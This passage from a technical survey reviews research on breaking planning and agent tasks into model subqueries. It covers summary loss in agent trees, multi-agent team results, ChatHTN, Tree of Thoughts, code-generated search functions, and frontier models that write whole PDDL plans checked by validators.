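In Checkers Jumping, the board holds everything the next call needs, but in most tasks a component has to summarize what it found for the next one. Rong He's *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) studies what happens to information in a tree of agents. The agents at the bottom discover findings (a fact, a file, a test result), and each agent above them summarizes what it receives. The tree's yield is the expected number of findings that reach the root, which writes the final answer. Its integrity is the chance that nothing false has entered the root's context.

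Suppose an agent given $b$ findings keeps each with probability $r(b)$. If $r(b)=1/b$, then on average every summary carries one finding and every tree delivers exactly one to the root, whatever its size or shape. This is the threshold in He's theory. A larger tree delivers more only if agents retain findings at a rate higher than $1/b$.

Now suppose that retention follows the rule $r(b)=Cb^{-\delta}$. Here $C$ is the chance that a single finding survives a summary with nothing competing against it, and $\delta$ measures how quickly crowding makes things worse. In a tree with $k$ tiers of summaries and $b$ inputs to each, there are $N=b^k$ findings, and each has to survive $k$ summaries. The yield is

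$$Y=N\left(Cb^{-\delta}\right)^k=C^kN^{1-\delta}.$$

The result doesn't depend on the number of inputs per agent. Smaller contexts lose less at each summary, but the findings pass through more summaries, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each tier still multiplies the yield by $C$, and since $C$ can't exceed one, a single agent that reads everything has the highest yield. He adds a factor $\mu$ for the chance that an agent understands the instructions from the one above it, which gives $C^k\mu^{k-1}N^{1-\delta}$.

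Integrity works the other way. If each item that the root reads is false with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that all of them are sound is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{N^{1/k}},$$

because a root with $k$ tiers reads only $N^{1/k}$ items. The table works this out for 100 findings, using He's estimates of $C=0.571$, $\delta=0.34$ and $\mu=0.939$, and an assumed error rate of 2%. The last column is the quantity that He's rule for choosing the number of tiers maximizes.

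| Tiers | Items the root reads | Yield | Integrity | Yield × integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
| 3 | about 5 | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |

Two tiers work best, but they lose nearly half the findings. The best number of tiers grows very slowly with the size of the task, reaching three for 10,000 findings and four for a million.

The algebra is proved, given the assumptions about retention. The constants are measured, but none of them by tracking findings as they move up a tree. He estimated $\delta$ from 600 logs of a research agent, by checking whether the agent was less likely to use a web page that arrived when its context already held many others. For $C$, He counted how often the agent mentioned a search result in its next turn, across 550 searches that returned a single result. This method treats an agent that rightly ignores a useless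 result as having lost a finding, as He acknowledges, so the true loss per tier could be much lower than 46%. The estimate of $\mu$ comes from 1,012 labelled runs of multi-agent systems, and mostly from one of those systems.

The integrity formula has a more basic weakness. It assumes that errors made lower in the tree are not passed up, so that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be false than a single finding. If false findings pass upwards as easily as true ones, the ten summaries in the two-tier example carry about 26 findings in total, and the chance of a clean root is about 59% instead of 82%. Isolation protects a system from whatever stays in a call's context, but not from a mistake in the call's output. Checkers Jumping is a worse case because the damaged board is the only thing that one call passes to the next.

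He's third consideration is cost. A single agent's token bill grows faster than the number of findings because the agent keeps rereading a longer context, so two tiers can examine more for the same money. By He's estimate, two tiers overtake a single agent at about 403 findings. The median coding session in the same data was far below that point, with 22 tool results for Claude Code and 40 for OpenAI's Codex.

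### How errors spread between agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader experiment that compared ways of dividing work without assuming a formula for what gets lost. They first tested 180 combinations of model, task set and architecture, and later extended this to 260. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents work alone, and the system joins their answers without checking them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator model assigns the work and reviews the results. Decentralized agents debate with one another, and hybrid teams combine the centralized and decentralized arrangements. All had the same tools and similar token budgets. None used ordinary code as the controller, and each agent ran its own loop of actions, so each agent's share of the work was much larger than a subquery.

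The best-known result is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the logs, how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate caused, not how many more tasks failed. They are hard to interpret, since independent agents took only 58% more turns than a single agent. Independent agents completed 37.0% of tasks and single agents 46.6%, so independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as often. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification had no significant effect on success. However, each architecture had one value of this measure for all the benchmarks, so the analysis had little chance of separating its effect from those of other differences between architectures.

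The kind of task mattered more. On financial research, centralized teams scored 81% higher than a single agent in relative terms, because one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news. On PlanCraft, which involves crafting items in Minecraft, every kind of team scored between 39% and 70% lower than a single agent. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and used much of its budget on messages.

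Kim and colleagues' statistical model has modest predictive power. It explained about 51% of the variation in success rates on held-out configurations in the original version, but only 37% with all 260 configurations. A simpler model using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added almost nothing. The full model identified the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, but these came from benchmarks also used to fit the model.

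Kim, Gu and colleagues' most robust finding is that teams of agents rarely help when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 cases on two benchmarks added later. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in 2026, they describe it as a practical rule for choosing an architecture, not a universal principle. The newest models tested were from the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generation, and stronger models will exceed 45% on more tasks.

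### When smaller steps help

The model must be able to solve each step from the context it receives. Including all the necessary information isn't enough, as the boards in Checkers Jumping show. Before a long run, developers can sample the steps and measure accuracy on each, as Meyerson and colleagues did for the Towers of Hanoi. They should look at the worst steps as well as the average. A step that the model usually gets wrong needs more context, a different representation or code to do it.

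The system also has to detect errors, or at least make them independent enough for a vote to remove. Detection is more powerful. According to Aksu, passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the check's acceptance rate for right answers to its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on a hard step, and a check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The accepted answers are then right 63% of the time, which is enough for voting to start working. With a perfect check, the code could retry until an answer passed, which would take 3.3 attempts on average.

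This calculation assumes that the check doesn't tend to fail where the model does. Counting checkers and running a program against good tests both meet that condition, but a second call to the same model may not. In *DIANOIA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that using three model reviewers instead of one on short programming tasks raised accuracy only from 84.6% to 85.8%, while using about 2.6 times as many tokens. The gain was much smaller than their theory predicts for independent reviewers.

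Finally, the program needs to be able to undo steps, because some errors show up only later. A wrong move in Checkers Jumping may look fine until no legal moves are left. If the program has saved earlier boards, it can return to one and try another move, much as StructuredAgent repairs a failed node or goes back to an earlier web page. An agent can't undo sending an email or paying for a printer, so such actions need to be checked beforehand. Where earlier states can be restored, a program that saves them, compares the options at each one and decides which to try next is running a search algorithm.

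## Models inside search algorithms: ChatHTN and Tree of Thoughts

Search algorithms can offer two guarantees that a language model can't: soundness, meaning every plan the algorithm returns achieves the goal under the stated rules, and completeness, meaning it finds a plan whenever one exists. When a model performs part of the search, either guarantee can fail, depending on which part the model performs and whether code checks its answers.

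### Hierarchical task networks

A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner starts with a list of tasks and splits the compound ones into subtasks until only primitive tasks remain, each of which corresponds to a single executable action. A method is a stored rule for splitting a compound task, along with the conditions under which the rule applies. In StructuredAgent's tree, a compound task would be an OR node over its methods, and a method would be an AND node over its subtasks.

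Suppose the task is to send a package to another city. One method splits it into a truck journey to the airport, a flight, and a second truck journey. Another method splits each truck journey into loading, driving and unloading. The planner keeps a formal record of where everything is, and every action has preconditions and effects. Loading, for example, requires the truck and the package to be in the same place, and its effect is that the package is in the truck.

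HTN planning's weakness is that someone has to write a method for every task in every situation. If the method for flights is missing, the planner finds no plan, even with a full description of how aeroplanes work.

### How ChatHTN fills a gap

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, use a language model to supply missing decompositions. Their planner takes the first task on its list and proceeds as follows:

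1. If the task is primitive and its preconditions hold, the code updates the state and adds the action to the plan. If they don't hold, the code backtracks.
2. If the task is compound, the code tries each stored method that applies.
3. If no method leads to a plan, the code sends the model the task, its intended effects, the current state and the available actions. The model writes a decomposition, and a second call converts it into a list of primitive tasks.
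4. After the subtasks from a method or the model, the code inserts a verifier task. This changes nothing, but its preconditions are the intended effects of the compound task.

Suppose the task is to fly a package from airport 1 to airport 2, and the model returns "load the plane, fly to airport 2". Both actions are possible, but they leave the package inside the plane. The verifier requires the package to be at airport 2, so the code rejects the decomposition. If the model instead loads a plane that is at a different airport, the loading action fails immediately. The code accepts only a sequence that works under the rules, such as load, fly and unload. The same check applies to every compound task, so any plan that ChatHTN returns is sound, even if the model is unreliable.

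Code does this completion check. StructuredAgent couldn't have one because nobody had formally defined a satisfactory printer. The guarantee covers only what people wrote down. For example, a sound plan can still ruin a package of vaccines if no rule mentions temperature.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues originally expected to need verifiers only for the uncertain parts. But when they mixed the model's decompositions with their own carefully written methods, the plans sometimes failed to achieve a task, even when most of the decompositions came from those methods. They therefore check every decomposition, including those from their own methods.

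ChatHTN may still fail to find a plan. The model may answer wrongly, and the code doesn't query it again at that point in the search. A decomposition can also pass its own verifier but leave a truck or plane in a place that makes a later task impossible. Many HTN planners can loop forever even without a model, and the model's answers caused further loops. The code therefore abandons any combination of state and task that it has already visited.

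Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN on only one problem in each of three domains. They removed methods and allowed up to five runs because GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied. In a house-cleaning domain, the first run always succeeded with at most two queries. In package delivery, the planner needed four runs when every method for the top-level task was missing. When the team made a problem unsolvable, ChatHTN correctly returned no plan. These tests illustrate the soundness proof but give little evidence of how often ChatHTN would succeed on new problems.

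### Learning methods from the model's answers

ChatHTN doesn't store the model's answers, so if a drone has to rescue Maria and then John from the same disaster area, the planner may query the model separately for each rescue. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) adds a step that turns a successful answer into a reusable method.

The code replaces the names in the answer with variables, so "Maria" becomes any survivor. It then uses goal regression to work out when the method applies. Starting from the intended effects, it goes backwards through the actions. If $g_i$ is the set of facts needed after action $i$, the facts needed before it are

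$$g_{i-1}=(g_i\setminus \text{add}_i)\cup \text{pre}_i,$$

where $\text{add}_i$ contains the facts that the action makes true and $\text{pre}_i$ contains its preconditions. For instance, dropping Maria at the safe haven makes it true that she is there, but requires her to be in the drone and the drone to be at the haven. Repeating this back to the first action gives the conditions for the whole sequence. The rule doesn't account for facts that actions make false, so a learned method might occasionally apply where it shouldn't. The verifier task still follows it, so such a mistake costs time but can't produce a wrong plan.

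Xu and Muñoz-Avila removed one method at a time and ran ten random problems in each of two domains. Learning consistently reduced the number of queries, and the planner solved at least as many problems as it did without learning. In some cases it solved more, because each repeated query it avoided was another chance for a wrong answer. They deleted the learned methods after each problem, so the reduction comes only from avoiding repeated queries within a problem.

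Success was lowest when the top-level method was missing, because the model then had to write the whole plan. Successful delivery plans had about 50 to 80 actions, far more than the few needed to fill a small gap. The learned methods are also less general than handwritten ones because they contain only primitive tasks. A method learned from rescuing two survivors at one location can't handle three, whereas a handwritten method can rescue one survivor and then call itself again.

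### When the model also judges states

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the model a larger role in the search. Code keeps a tree of partial solutions and decides which to extend, while the model proposes the next steps (the "thoughts") and judges how promising each resulting partial solution is.

"Tree of Thoughts" tested its method on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution starts with $13-9=4$, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. At each of three steps, GPT-4 proposed several possible next equations and rated each resulting set of numbers three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the code kept the best five. The search solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, compared with 4% for a single chain of thought and 49% for the best of 100 chains. Keeping only one candidate at each step solved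 45%.

The model both wrote and rated the new states here, so the search had no independent check on either. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) divides this work differently in its blocks puzzle example. The model proposes three moves and estimates the remaining distance to the goal, but a simulator tests whether the goal has been reached. A mistaken estimate can misdirect the search, but it can't make an unfinished arrangement count as a solution.

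In Yao and colleagues' crossword experiment, the model judged whether every remaining clue in a partly filled 5×5 grid could still be filled. If it considered any clue impossible, the code pruned that branch and backtracked. The method got 60% of words right and solved 4 of 20 puzzles.

GPT-4 sometimes marked a correct grid for pruning. For example, it mistook the answer "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search reached the correct solution in four puzzles, three of which it couldn't solve with pruning. But it used so many of its 100 steps on bad branches that overall word accuracy fell to 41.5%, so even unreliable pruning was better than none within that limit. The search also submitted only one of the four solutions, because the rule for choosing the final grid missed the others.

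Yao and colleagues argue that the tree improves interpretability because people can read its contents. In the "agend" case, for example, a person who knows the word can see exactly why the search dropped the branch. But most readers wouldn't know the word, and a readable judgment may still be unfaithful to the model's actual reasoning.

### Accuracy on each kind of subquery

Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, measured how accurately Qwen3 14B, a small open model, did the separate jobs within a tree search. They used Blocksworld, a standard planning test about stacking blocks. The table shows scores out of 50 for questions in ordinary language.

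| Subquery | Without thinking first | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|
| List all valid actions | 1 | 48 |
| Propose a valid next action | 23 | 43 |
| Propose an optimal next action | 12 | 34 |
| Work out the result of each action separately | 32 | 45 |
| Check whether a plan reaches the goal | 48 | 48 |
| Decide whether to prune a state | 26 | 50 |
| Decide whether to prune, with no duplicates | 0 | 1 |

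Goal checking was the most reliable task, with a score of 47 when the questions used formal notation. But the incorrect plans in this test were random sequences of actions. Plans with only one wrong move would be harder to reject, and a real search produces many of them.

The last two rows test pruning by novelty, an idea from classical planning. A classical planner can discard a state that adds no new fact, or no new combination of a few facts, to those in the states already seen. Hamm and Ajanovic gave the model a list of earlier states and asked it whether the new one was novel. In the first version of the test, most states that needed pruning were exact duplicates, and the model caught them. In the second, every state differed from the earlier ones but still failed the classical novelty test, and the model kept nearly all of them. Code can find exact duplicates with a simple lookup if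 the states have a fixed notation.

The team also varied how the model generates new states. In one version, a single query produces the next state. In the other, one query chooses an action and another works out its result, which is closer to the usual advice to make each question small. The next table shows the results of depth-first search with thinking on, again out of 50, and the average number of tokens per problem.

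| Domain and generation | Solved without pruning | Solved with pruning | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, one query | 47 | 42 | 330,000 | 18,000 |
| Blocksworld, two queries | 45 | 33 | 686,000 | 43,000 |
| Package delivery, one query | 47 | 48 | 69,000 | 9,000 |
| Package delivery, two queries | 48 | 24 | 204,000 | 43,000 |

Without pruning, splitting the step hardly changed the number of problems solved, but it used two to three times as many tokens. With pruning, it also made the search much less successful. Hamm and Ajanovic think that more queries create more opportunities for mistakes. Another possibility is that the model prunes wrongly described states because they look like ones the search has already visited. On competition mathematics without thinking, however, the two-query version solved 17 problems, compared with 9 for the one-query version.

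Small changes in wording also had large effects. The model kept confusing "pick up", which applies to a block on the table, with "unstack", which applies to a block on another block. One added example raised its valid next actions from 43 to 50. Without the example, the basic tree search solved nothing. (GPT-5 solved all the Blocksworld problems it received without any tree search, so these weaknesses belong to a small model.)

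### Mistakes that remove solutions

The difference between a mistake in expansion and a mistake in pruning follows from two definitions in *Automating Thought of Search* by Cao, Katz and colleagues (2026). Let $A$ be the set of actions available in a state $s$, and let $f(s,a)$ be the true result of action $a$. A function that generates successors is sound if

$$\text{succ}(s)\subseteq\{(a,f(s,a)) : a\in A\},$$

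so that it never invents a move or a result. It is complete if the opposite inclusion holds, so that it never leaves one out.

Code that implements the rules can immediately reject an invalid move that the model proposes during expansion, as ChatHTN does. This check won't catch a good move the model omits or a good branch it prunes, because neither error produces an invalid move. To confirm that a branch contains no good plan, the code would have to search it, which pruning is meant to avoid. The run may therefore end without a plan or with a worse one.

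Pruning mistakes compound with depth, like other step errors. If a puzzle's only solution has ten steps and the model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly pruning each one, the solution survives about 60% of the time. If a puzzle has many solutions, the search can still succeed after wrongly pruning some of them.

Leaving a candidate out during expansion can have the same effect as pruning it, but the omission is often easier to repair because the code can request more candidates. To recover from a pruning mistake, the code has to return to branches it rejected. *On the Roles of LLMs in Planning* (Zhuo, Chen and Pan, 2024) describes a planner that does this, called LLMs4Plan.

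LLMs4Plan extends Graphplan, a classical planner that builds alternating layers of facts and actions until the goal appears, then works backwards to find a compatible set of actions. Normally, a layer includes every action whose preconditions appear in the layer before. LLMs4Plan has the model choose a small promising subset instead, and also sort the sets of actions for the backward search. To guard against bad pruning, it lowers the pruning probability with each attempt:

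$$\kappa_i=\kappa_0^{\,i}.$$

If the starting value is 0.8, the probability is 0.64 on the second attempt, 0.33 on the fifth and 0.11 on the tenth. An action that the model always rejects therefore becomes more likely to stay in the graph with each attempt. As the probability approaches zero, the search approaches ordinary Graphplan and regains its completeness. But the algorithm stops after a fixed number of attempts, so in practice it can still miss a solution.

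When GPT-4 did both the pruning and the sorting, the average number of nodes in the backward search on package-delivery problems fell from about 1.26 million to 59. Pruning alone reduced it to 85, and sorting alone to 1,226. Sorting is safer than pruning because it changes only the order of exploration, but it doesn't always help this much. On problems about a robot carrying objects between rooms, sorting alone only cut the average from 8.5 million nodes to 4.9 million, while pruning alone cut it to about 11,000. These counts don't include the time spent on model calls, which Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge slows their planner down.

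The success rates are harder to interpret. LLMs4Plan with GPT-4 solved all 100 problems and Graphplan solved 79, but the team had randomly deleted preconditions and effects from some of the domain files, which define the actions. This puts Graphplan at a disadvantage because it relies on complete definitions. With the weaker GPT-3.5 making the choices, LLMs4Plan solved only 33 problems, far fewer than Graphplan by itself. The falling probability evidently didn't make up for the weaker model's choices within the limits of the test, which also counted overlong plans as failures. Even GPT-4 made more pruning errors in deeper layers, where the prompts were longer.

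*Inspire or Predict?* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Zhuo co-wrote, gives the model a smaller role. A classical planner works through a series of subproblems, and the code calls the model only when the planner runs out of time on one. The method worked better when the model predicted an intermediate state for the planner to aim for than when it chose actions.

### The case for asking once

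*Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) argues against calling a model at every node. If the model generates the successors, the search loses its soundness. Restoring soundness takes a separate mechanism that can tell valid successors from invalid ones, and this has to be symbolic to give a guarantee. But such a mechanism may be able to generate the successors without the model. A model is well suited to writing this mechanism as code, so the paper uses it for that and then leaves it out of the search.

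For the Game of 24, GPT-4 was prompted to write two Python functions. One takes a list of numbers and returns every list that a single operation can produce, and the other tests whether a list contains only 24. On average, the first took 1.2 exchanges to get right and the second took one. An ordinary breadth-first search then used these functions to look for solutions.

The search is tiny by a computer's standards. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows six operations (a sum, a product, and two orders each for subtraction and division), which gives 36 states. Three numbers allow 18 operations and two allow six, so there are at most

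$$1+36+648+3{,}888=4{,}573$$

states. The code correctly handled all 1,362 games in the collection, including the only one without a solution, in between 2 and 7 seconds. A single GPT-4 answer took about as long. Tree of Thoughts used roughly 100 calls per game, so the full collection would have taken about 136,000 calls, with no guarantee for any of the answers.

This is a strong argument against using Tree of Thoughts for the Game of 24, and it applies to ChatHTN too. ChatHTN already has complete code for every action, so a classical planner could search for "load, fly, unload" without a model. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues mention an earlier HTN system that filled gaps this way. The model might still be faster when there are many possible actions, but they didn't compare it with a classical planner.

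The argument is weaker where checking a step is much easier than listing all the possible ones. Code can check whether an edit to a program passes the tests, but it can't usefully list every edit. The argument doesn't apply where nobody can write the rules, as in creative writing, where no goal test in Python could replace the model's judgement. Yao and colleagues also used their method for creative writing, and in a blind comparison of 100 pairs, people preferred its passages in 41 and ordinary chain-of-thought passages in 21.

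Katz and colleagues also needed a person who could recognize errors in the code. Cao and colleagues replaced that person's feedback with unit tests. One test checks that the list containing 24 and 1 doesn't count as a solution. Another checks that each successor is exactly one number shorter than the list it came from. If a test fails, the program sends the model the failing example and asks for a correction. For most of the models they tried, at least one of five attempts reached 100% accuracy in each domain.

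Passing tests doesn't prove that code is sound or complete, so Cao and colleagues still validate every solution. However, code can work without being strictly complete. Cao and colleagues expect the successors of 6 and 4 to include −2, but a function shown in Katz and colleagues' paper returns only the positive difference. This loses no solutions in this game, because a player can always reverse the order of a subtraction.

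This design is easier to interpret because a person can review two short functions once instead of thousands of separate judgements. An error in the functions affects every problem, but it is repeatable, so an engineer can find it and fix it for all of them.

### Heuristics that the model writes

Successor and goal-test functions define a search but don't guide it. Larger problems also need a heuristic, which guides the search by estimating how far each state is from the goal. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) had models write heuristics for HTN planning as Python code.

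The model receives the formal description of a domain, its smallest and largest problems, and a sample heuristic for a different domain. It returns a program that estimates how many actions the remaining tasks will take. One heuristic that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for a domain about moving crates adds four actions (lift, load, unload and drop) for each crate stacked on the target. The researchers generate several candidates, discard those that fail on the smallest problem, and run the planner without further model calls.

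The planner uses the estimates only to decide what to try first, so bad estimates can slow the search, perhaps past the time limit, but can't remove a solution. Tree of Thoughts and LLMs4Plan use the model's judgement to remove options, so a wrong judgement can remove a solution.

On 180 problems in seven domains, a configuration fixed in advance solved 143, while two standard general-purpose heuristics in the same planner solved 132 and 130. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the fixed configuration specified the model and search algorithm for each domain but took the best of that model's candidates on each problem, while the standard heuristics got the best of three search algorithms. Choosing the best model and algorithm after the fact raised the total to 155, about level with PANDA, a leading HTN planner, which solved 153.

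On the problems that both solved, the fixed configuration searched about as many nodes as the better of the two standard heuristics. Its advantage came from larger problems that the standard heuristics couldn't finish. The written heuristics helped most where a task's cost depends heavily on the current state, as with a crate under a tall stack, and least where the methods already determined most of the cost.

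Only 482 of the 928 candidate programs solved at least one problem. Most of the failures were basic programming errors, such as a constructor that required an argument the planner didn't supply. Most of these errors stop the program before or during its first test, so the researchers could discard the faulty candidates automatically. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced no usable heuristic in five of the six domains where the team tried them.

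## Frontier models that write whole plans

Researchers designed Tree of Thoughts, LLMs4Plan and similar methods when language models could rarely write a valid plan on their own. Much of the evidence for this came from PlanBench, a set of classical planning problems such as stacking blocks and moving packages. The models' plans often looked plausible but failed when a program checked them, and they got worse when testers replaced the names of actions and objects with meaningless words. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) describes how these failures led to systems in which an external verifier, not the model, is responsible for correctness.

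The view that models can't plan still had support in 2025. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models 93 problems from five domains, including mixing drinks and tidying a house. OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking did best, each solving 63.4%, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all but two problems. Even in o1's plans, only 73.4% of the steps were executable.

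### 360 fresh tasks

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that newer models had caught up with the best planners. The results were first posted in November 2025 and have since been extended to later models. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, which reduced the chance that a model had seen the solutions in training. The tasks are also much harder than PlanBench's. PlanBench's block-stacking problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks and can take more than 1,000.

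Each model received the task in PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for actions, starting conditions and goals). The prompt also contained two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models had no tools and had to write out every step. A program called VAL then checked each plan against the rules. The three classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

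The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved. For the last column, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

| System | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
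| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks, so it is safer to call them level. Gemini did better in a domain about making and serving sandwiches, solving 44 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 23, but worse in Rovers, a logistics domain, where it solved 16 to Scorpion Maidu's 31.

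GPT-5's longest valid plan had 1,729 steps. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step would get a plan of that length entirely right only 18% of the time. But a long plan doesn't necessarily contain many hard decisions. In block stacking, the Gemini models often put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch, which takes many steps but little foresight. Corrêa and colleagues found that models did especially well in domains with repetitive patterns of action.

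The random names test whether a model depends on familiar words. GPT-5 evidently did to some extent, since it lost 53 tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognized four of the domains despite the random names, for instance identifying the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from the layout of its grid, but never recognized the other four. It lost seven of 104 tasks in the domains it recognized and seven of 141 in the others. If memories of known domains explained its scores, the losses should have been concentrated in the domains it didn't recognize.

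The models need far more computation than classical planners. A classical planner runs on one processor core and often finishes in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Models also guarantee neither soundness nor completeness, so the program still needs a validator like VAL. But when someone has written down the rules, asking a model for a whole plan in one call and then validating it is now a serious alternative to hundreds of small queries.

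### A whole plan or one action at a time

Writing the whole plan first can also work better than choosing actions one by one. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested both approaches on 50 tasks with four older models, including GPT-4o. A hidden PDDL model checked every action, and a single impossible action meant failure. The best whole-plan method solved 78% of the solvable tasks, while the best step-by-step agent solved 40%.

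The environment didn't force the lower score, because an agent could have written a complete plan and then carried it out. The agents could also look up the current state at any time, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. Adding a second call to criticize each proposed action didn't help. The critic saw the same history as the agent and couldn't look up the state.

Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and scored lower for three of the four models. With only 40 solvable tasks, none of the differences between prompting methods is statistically reliable. The team also deliberately chose models that don't reason at length before answering, so the percentages are a poor guide to current performance. The results do suggest that small steps aren't automatically safer when the model still decides what to do next.

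The models had trouble with unsolvable tasks in both forms. They recognized that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts, and in nearly all the others they tried to solve it.

### Leaving the search to a classical planner

If frontier models can write whole plans, extra structure may no longer be worth its cost. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, compared direct planning with a pipeline that starts from the same description in ordinary language:

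1. The model lists the objects, goals and constraints, then writes them in PDDL.
2. A classical planner searches for a plan, and a validator reports any errors.
3. An orchestrator model reads the logs and picks a repair agent, such as one that fixes syntax or one that looks for missing constraints.
4. The planner tries again with the repaired PDDL, within a budget of four rounds.
5. The model translates the finished plan back into ordinary language.

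The repair calls are narrow subqueries, but the classical planner does all the searching. The table compares the two methods on four sets of PlanBench problems.

| PlanBench problems | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, pipeline | Gemini-3-flash, direct | Gemini-3-flash, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Blocks, disguised names | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
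| Logistics, disguised names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% directly and 91.6% with the pipeline, and the older Gemini-2.5-flash also gained 15 points. For Gemini-3-flash, the two reported averages differ by 0.1 points.

### Does structure matter less as models improve?

The two Gemini models fit the idea that better models need less structure, but the GPT models don't. GPT-5.4 gained about 70 points from the pipeline because its direct score was so low, far below that of the smaller and older GPT-5-mini. Ability alone doesn't easily explain that gap. The models may have reasoned for different lengths of time before answering, in which case the gap would partly reflect their settings.

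Gemini-3-flash also had almost no room to improve, because it already scores about 98% on PlanBench. Its result shows that the benchmark has become too easy for it, not that structure has stopped being useful. The harder tasks from Corrêa and colleagues are more informative. The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu in the eight domains imply that running both on every task and keeping any plan that VAL accepts would solve at least 279 of the 360 tasks, compared with 245 for Gemini alone. Classical search therefore still solves tasks that Gemini misses, even though Gemini matches it overall.

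La Malfa and colleagues' scoring method adds some uncertainty. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched a reference answer, and when it judged the same results three times, success rates on a single set of problems varied by up to 12 points. This variation is far too small to explain GPT-5.4's gain, but it means a gap of 0.1 points can't be distinguished from zero.

Structure can also make a good model perform worse. On difficult Sokoban puzzles, the pipeline lowered Gemini-2.5-flash from 78% to 20% and Gemini-3-flash from 76% to 68%. A mistake in the PDDL makes the planner solve the wrong problem, a weakness that direct planning lacks. ChatHTN's soundness depends on rules that people wrote, but in this pipeline the model writes the rules too. A validator that uses the same PDDL will accept a plan that is valid under incorrect rules.

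In the original pipeline, a large model chooses the next repair agent. Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, trained a small model to make this choice by returning only the number of one of 21 agents. Fixed rules handle the obvious cases, such as a syntax error. The small model matched or exceeded the success rate of a GPT-5-mini orchestrator, while the cost of choosing agents fell from $0.18 to $0.004 per task. The team trained it on GPT-5-mini's choices in runs that ended with a valid plan. They call each choice "demonstrably correct", which is too strong, because a run can succeed despite an unhelpful repair.

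### One extra sentence

Real requests often include an unusual condition, such as the borderless photos in the printer task. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such conditions for each of two simple domains, stacking blocks and finding a coin in a house.

In one example, a red block sits on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them, and the task is to swap the red and blue blocks. With no conditions, this takes four actions. One condition requires the yellow block to move immediately after the red one, which adds two actions in the middle of the plan. Another forbids stacks of more than one block, so no valid plan exists.

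Adding one sentence of this kind often halved the share of correct plans, whether models wrote the plan directly or wrote a formal description for a solver. Even Gemini-3-Flash, which had near-perfect PlanBench scores, did about 30% worse.

Without extra conditions, formal descriptions held up better than direct planning on problems with 50 blocks and on problems with meaningless names. This robustness disappeared once the researchers added a condition, and scores on the renamed problems fell by two thirds or more. Typical mistakes included omitting facts that the condition needed and giving actions the wrong preconditions.

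Newer models may well handle such conditions better. But the high scores in the test by Corrêa and colleagues came from tasks with complete formal rules, so they don't show that a model will correctly interpret an unusual request. A faster or more reliable search also won't correct a wrong formal description.

### Do agents follow their own plans?

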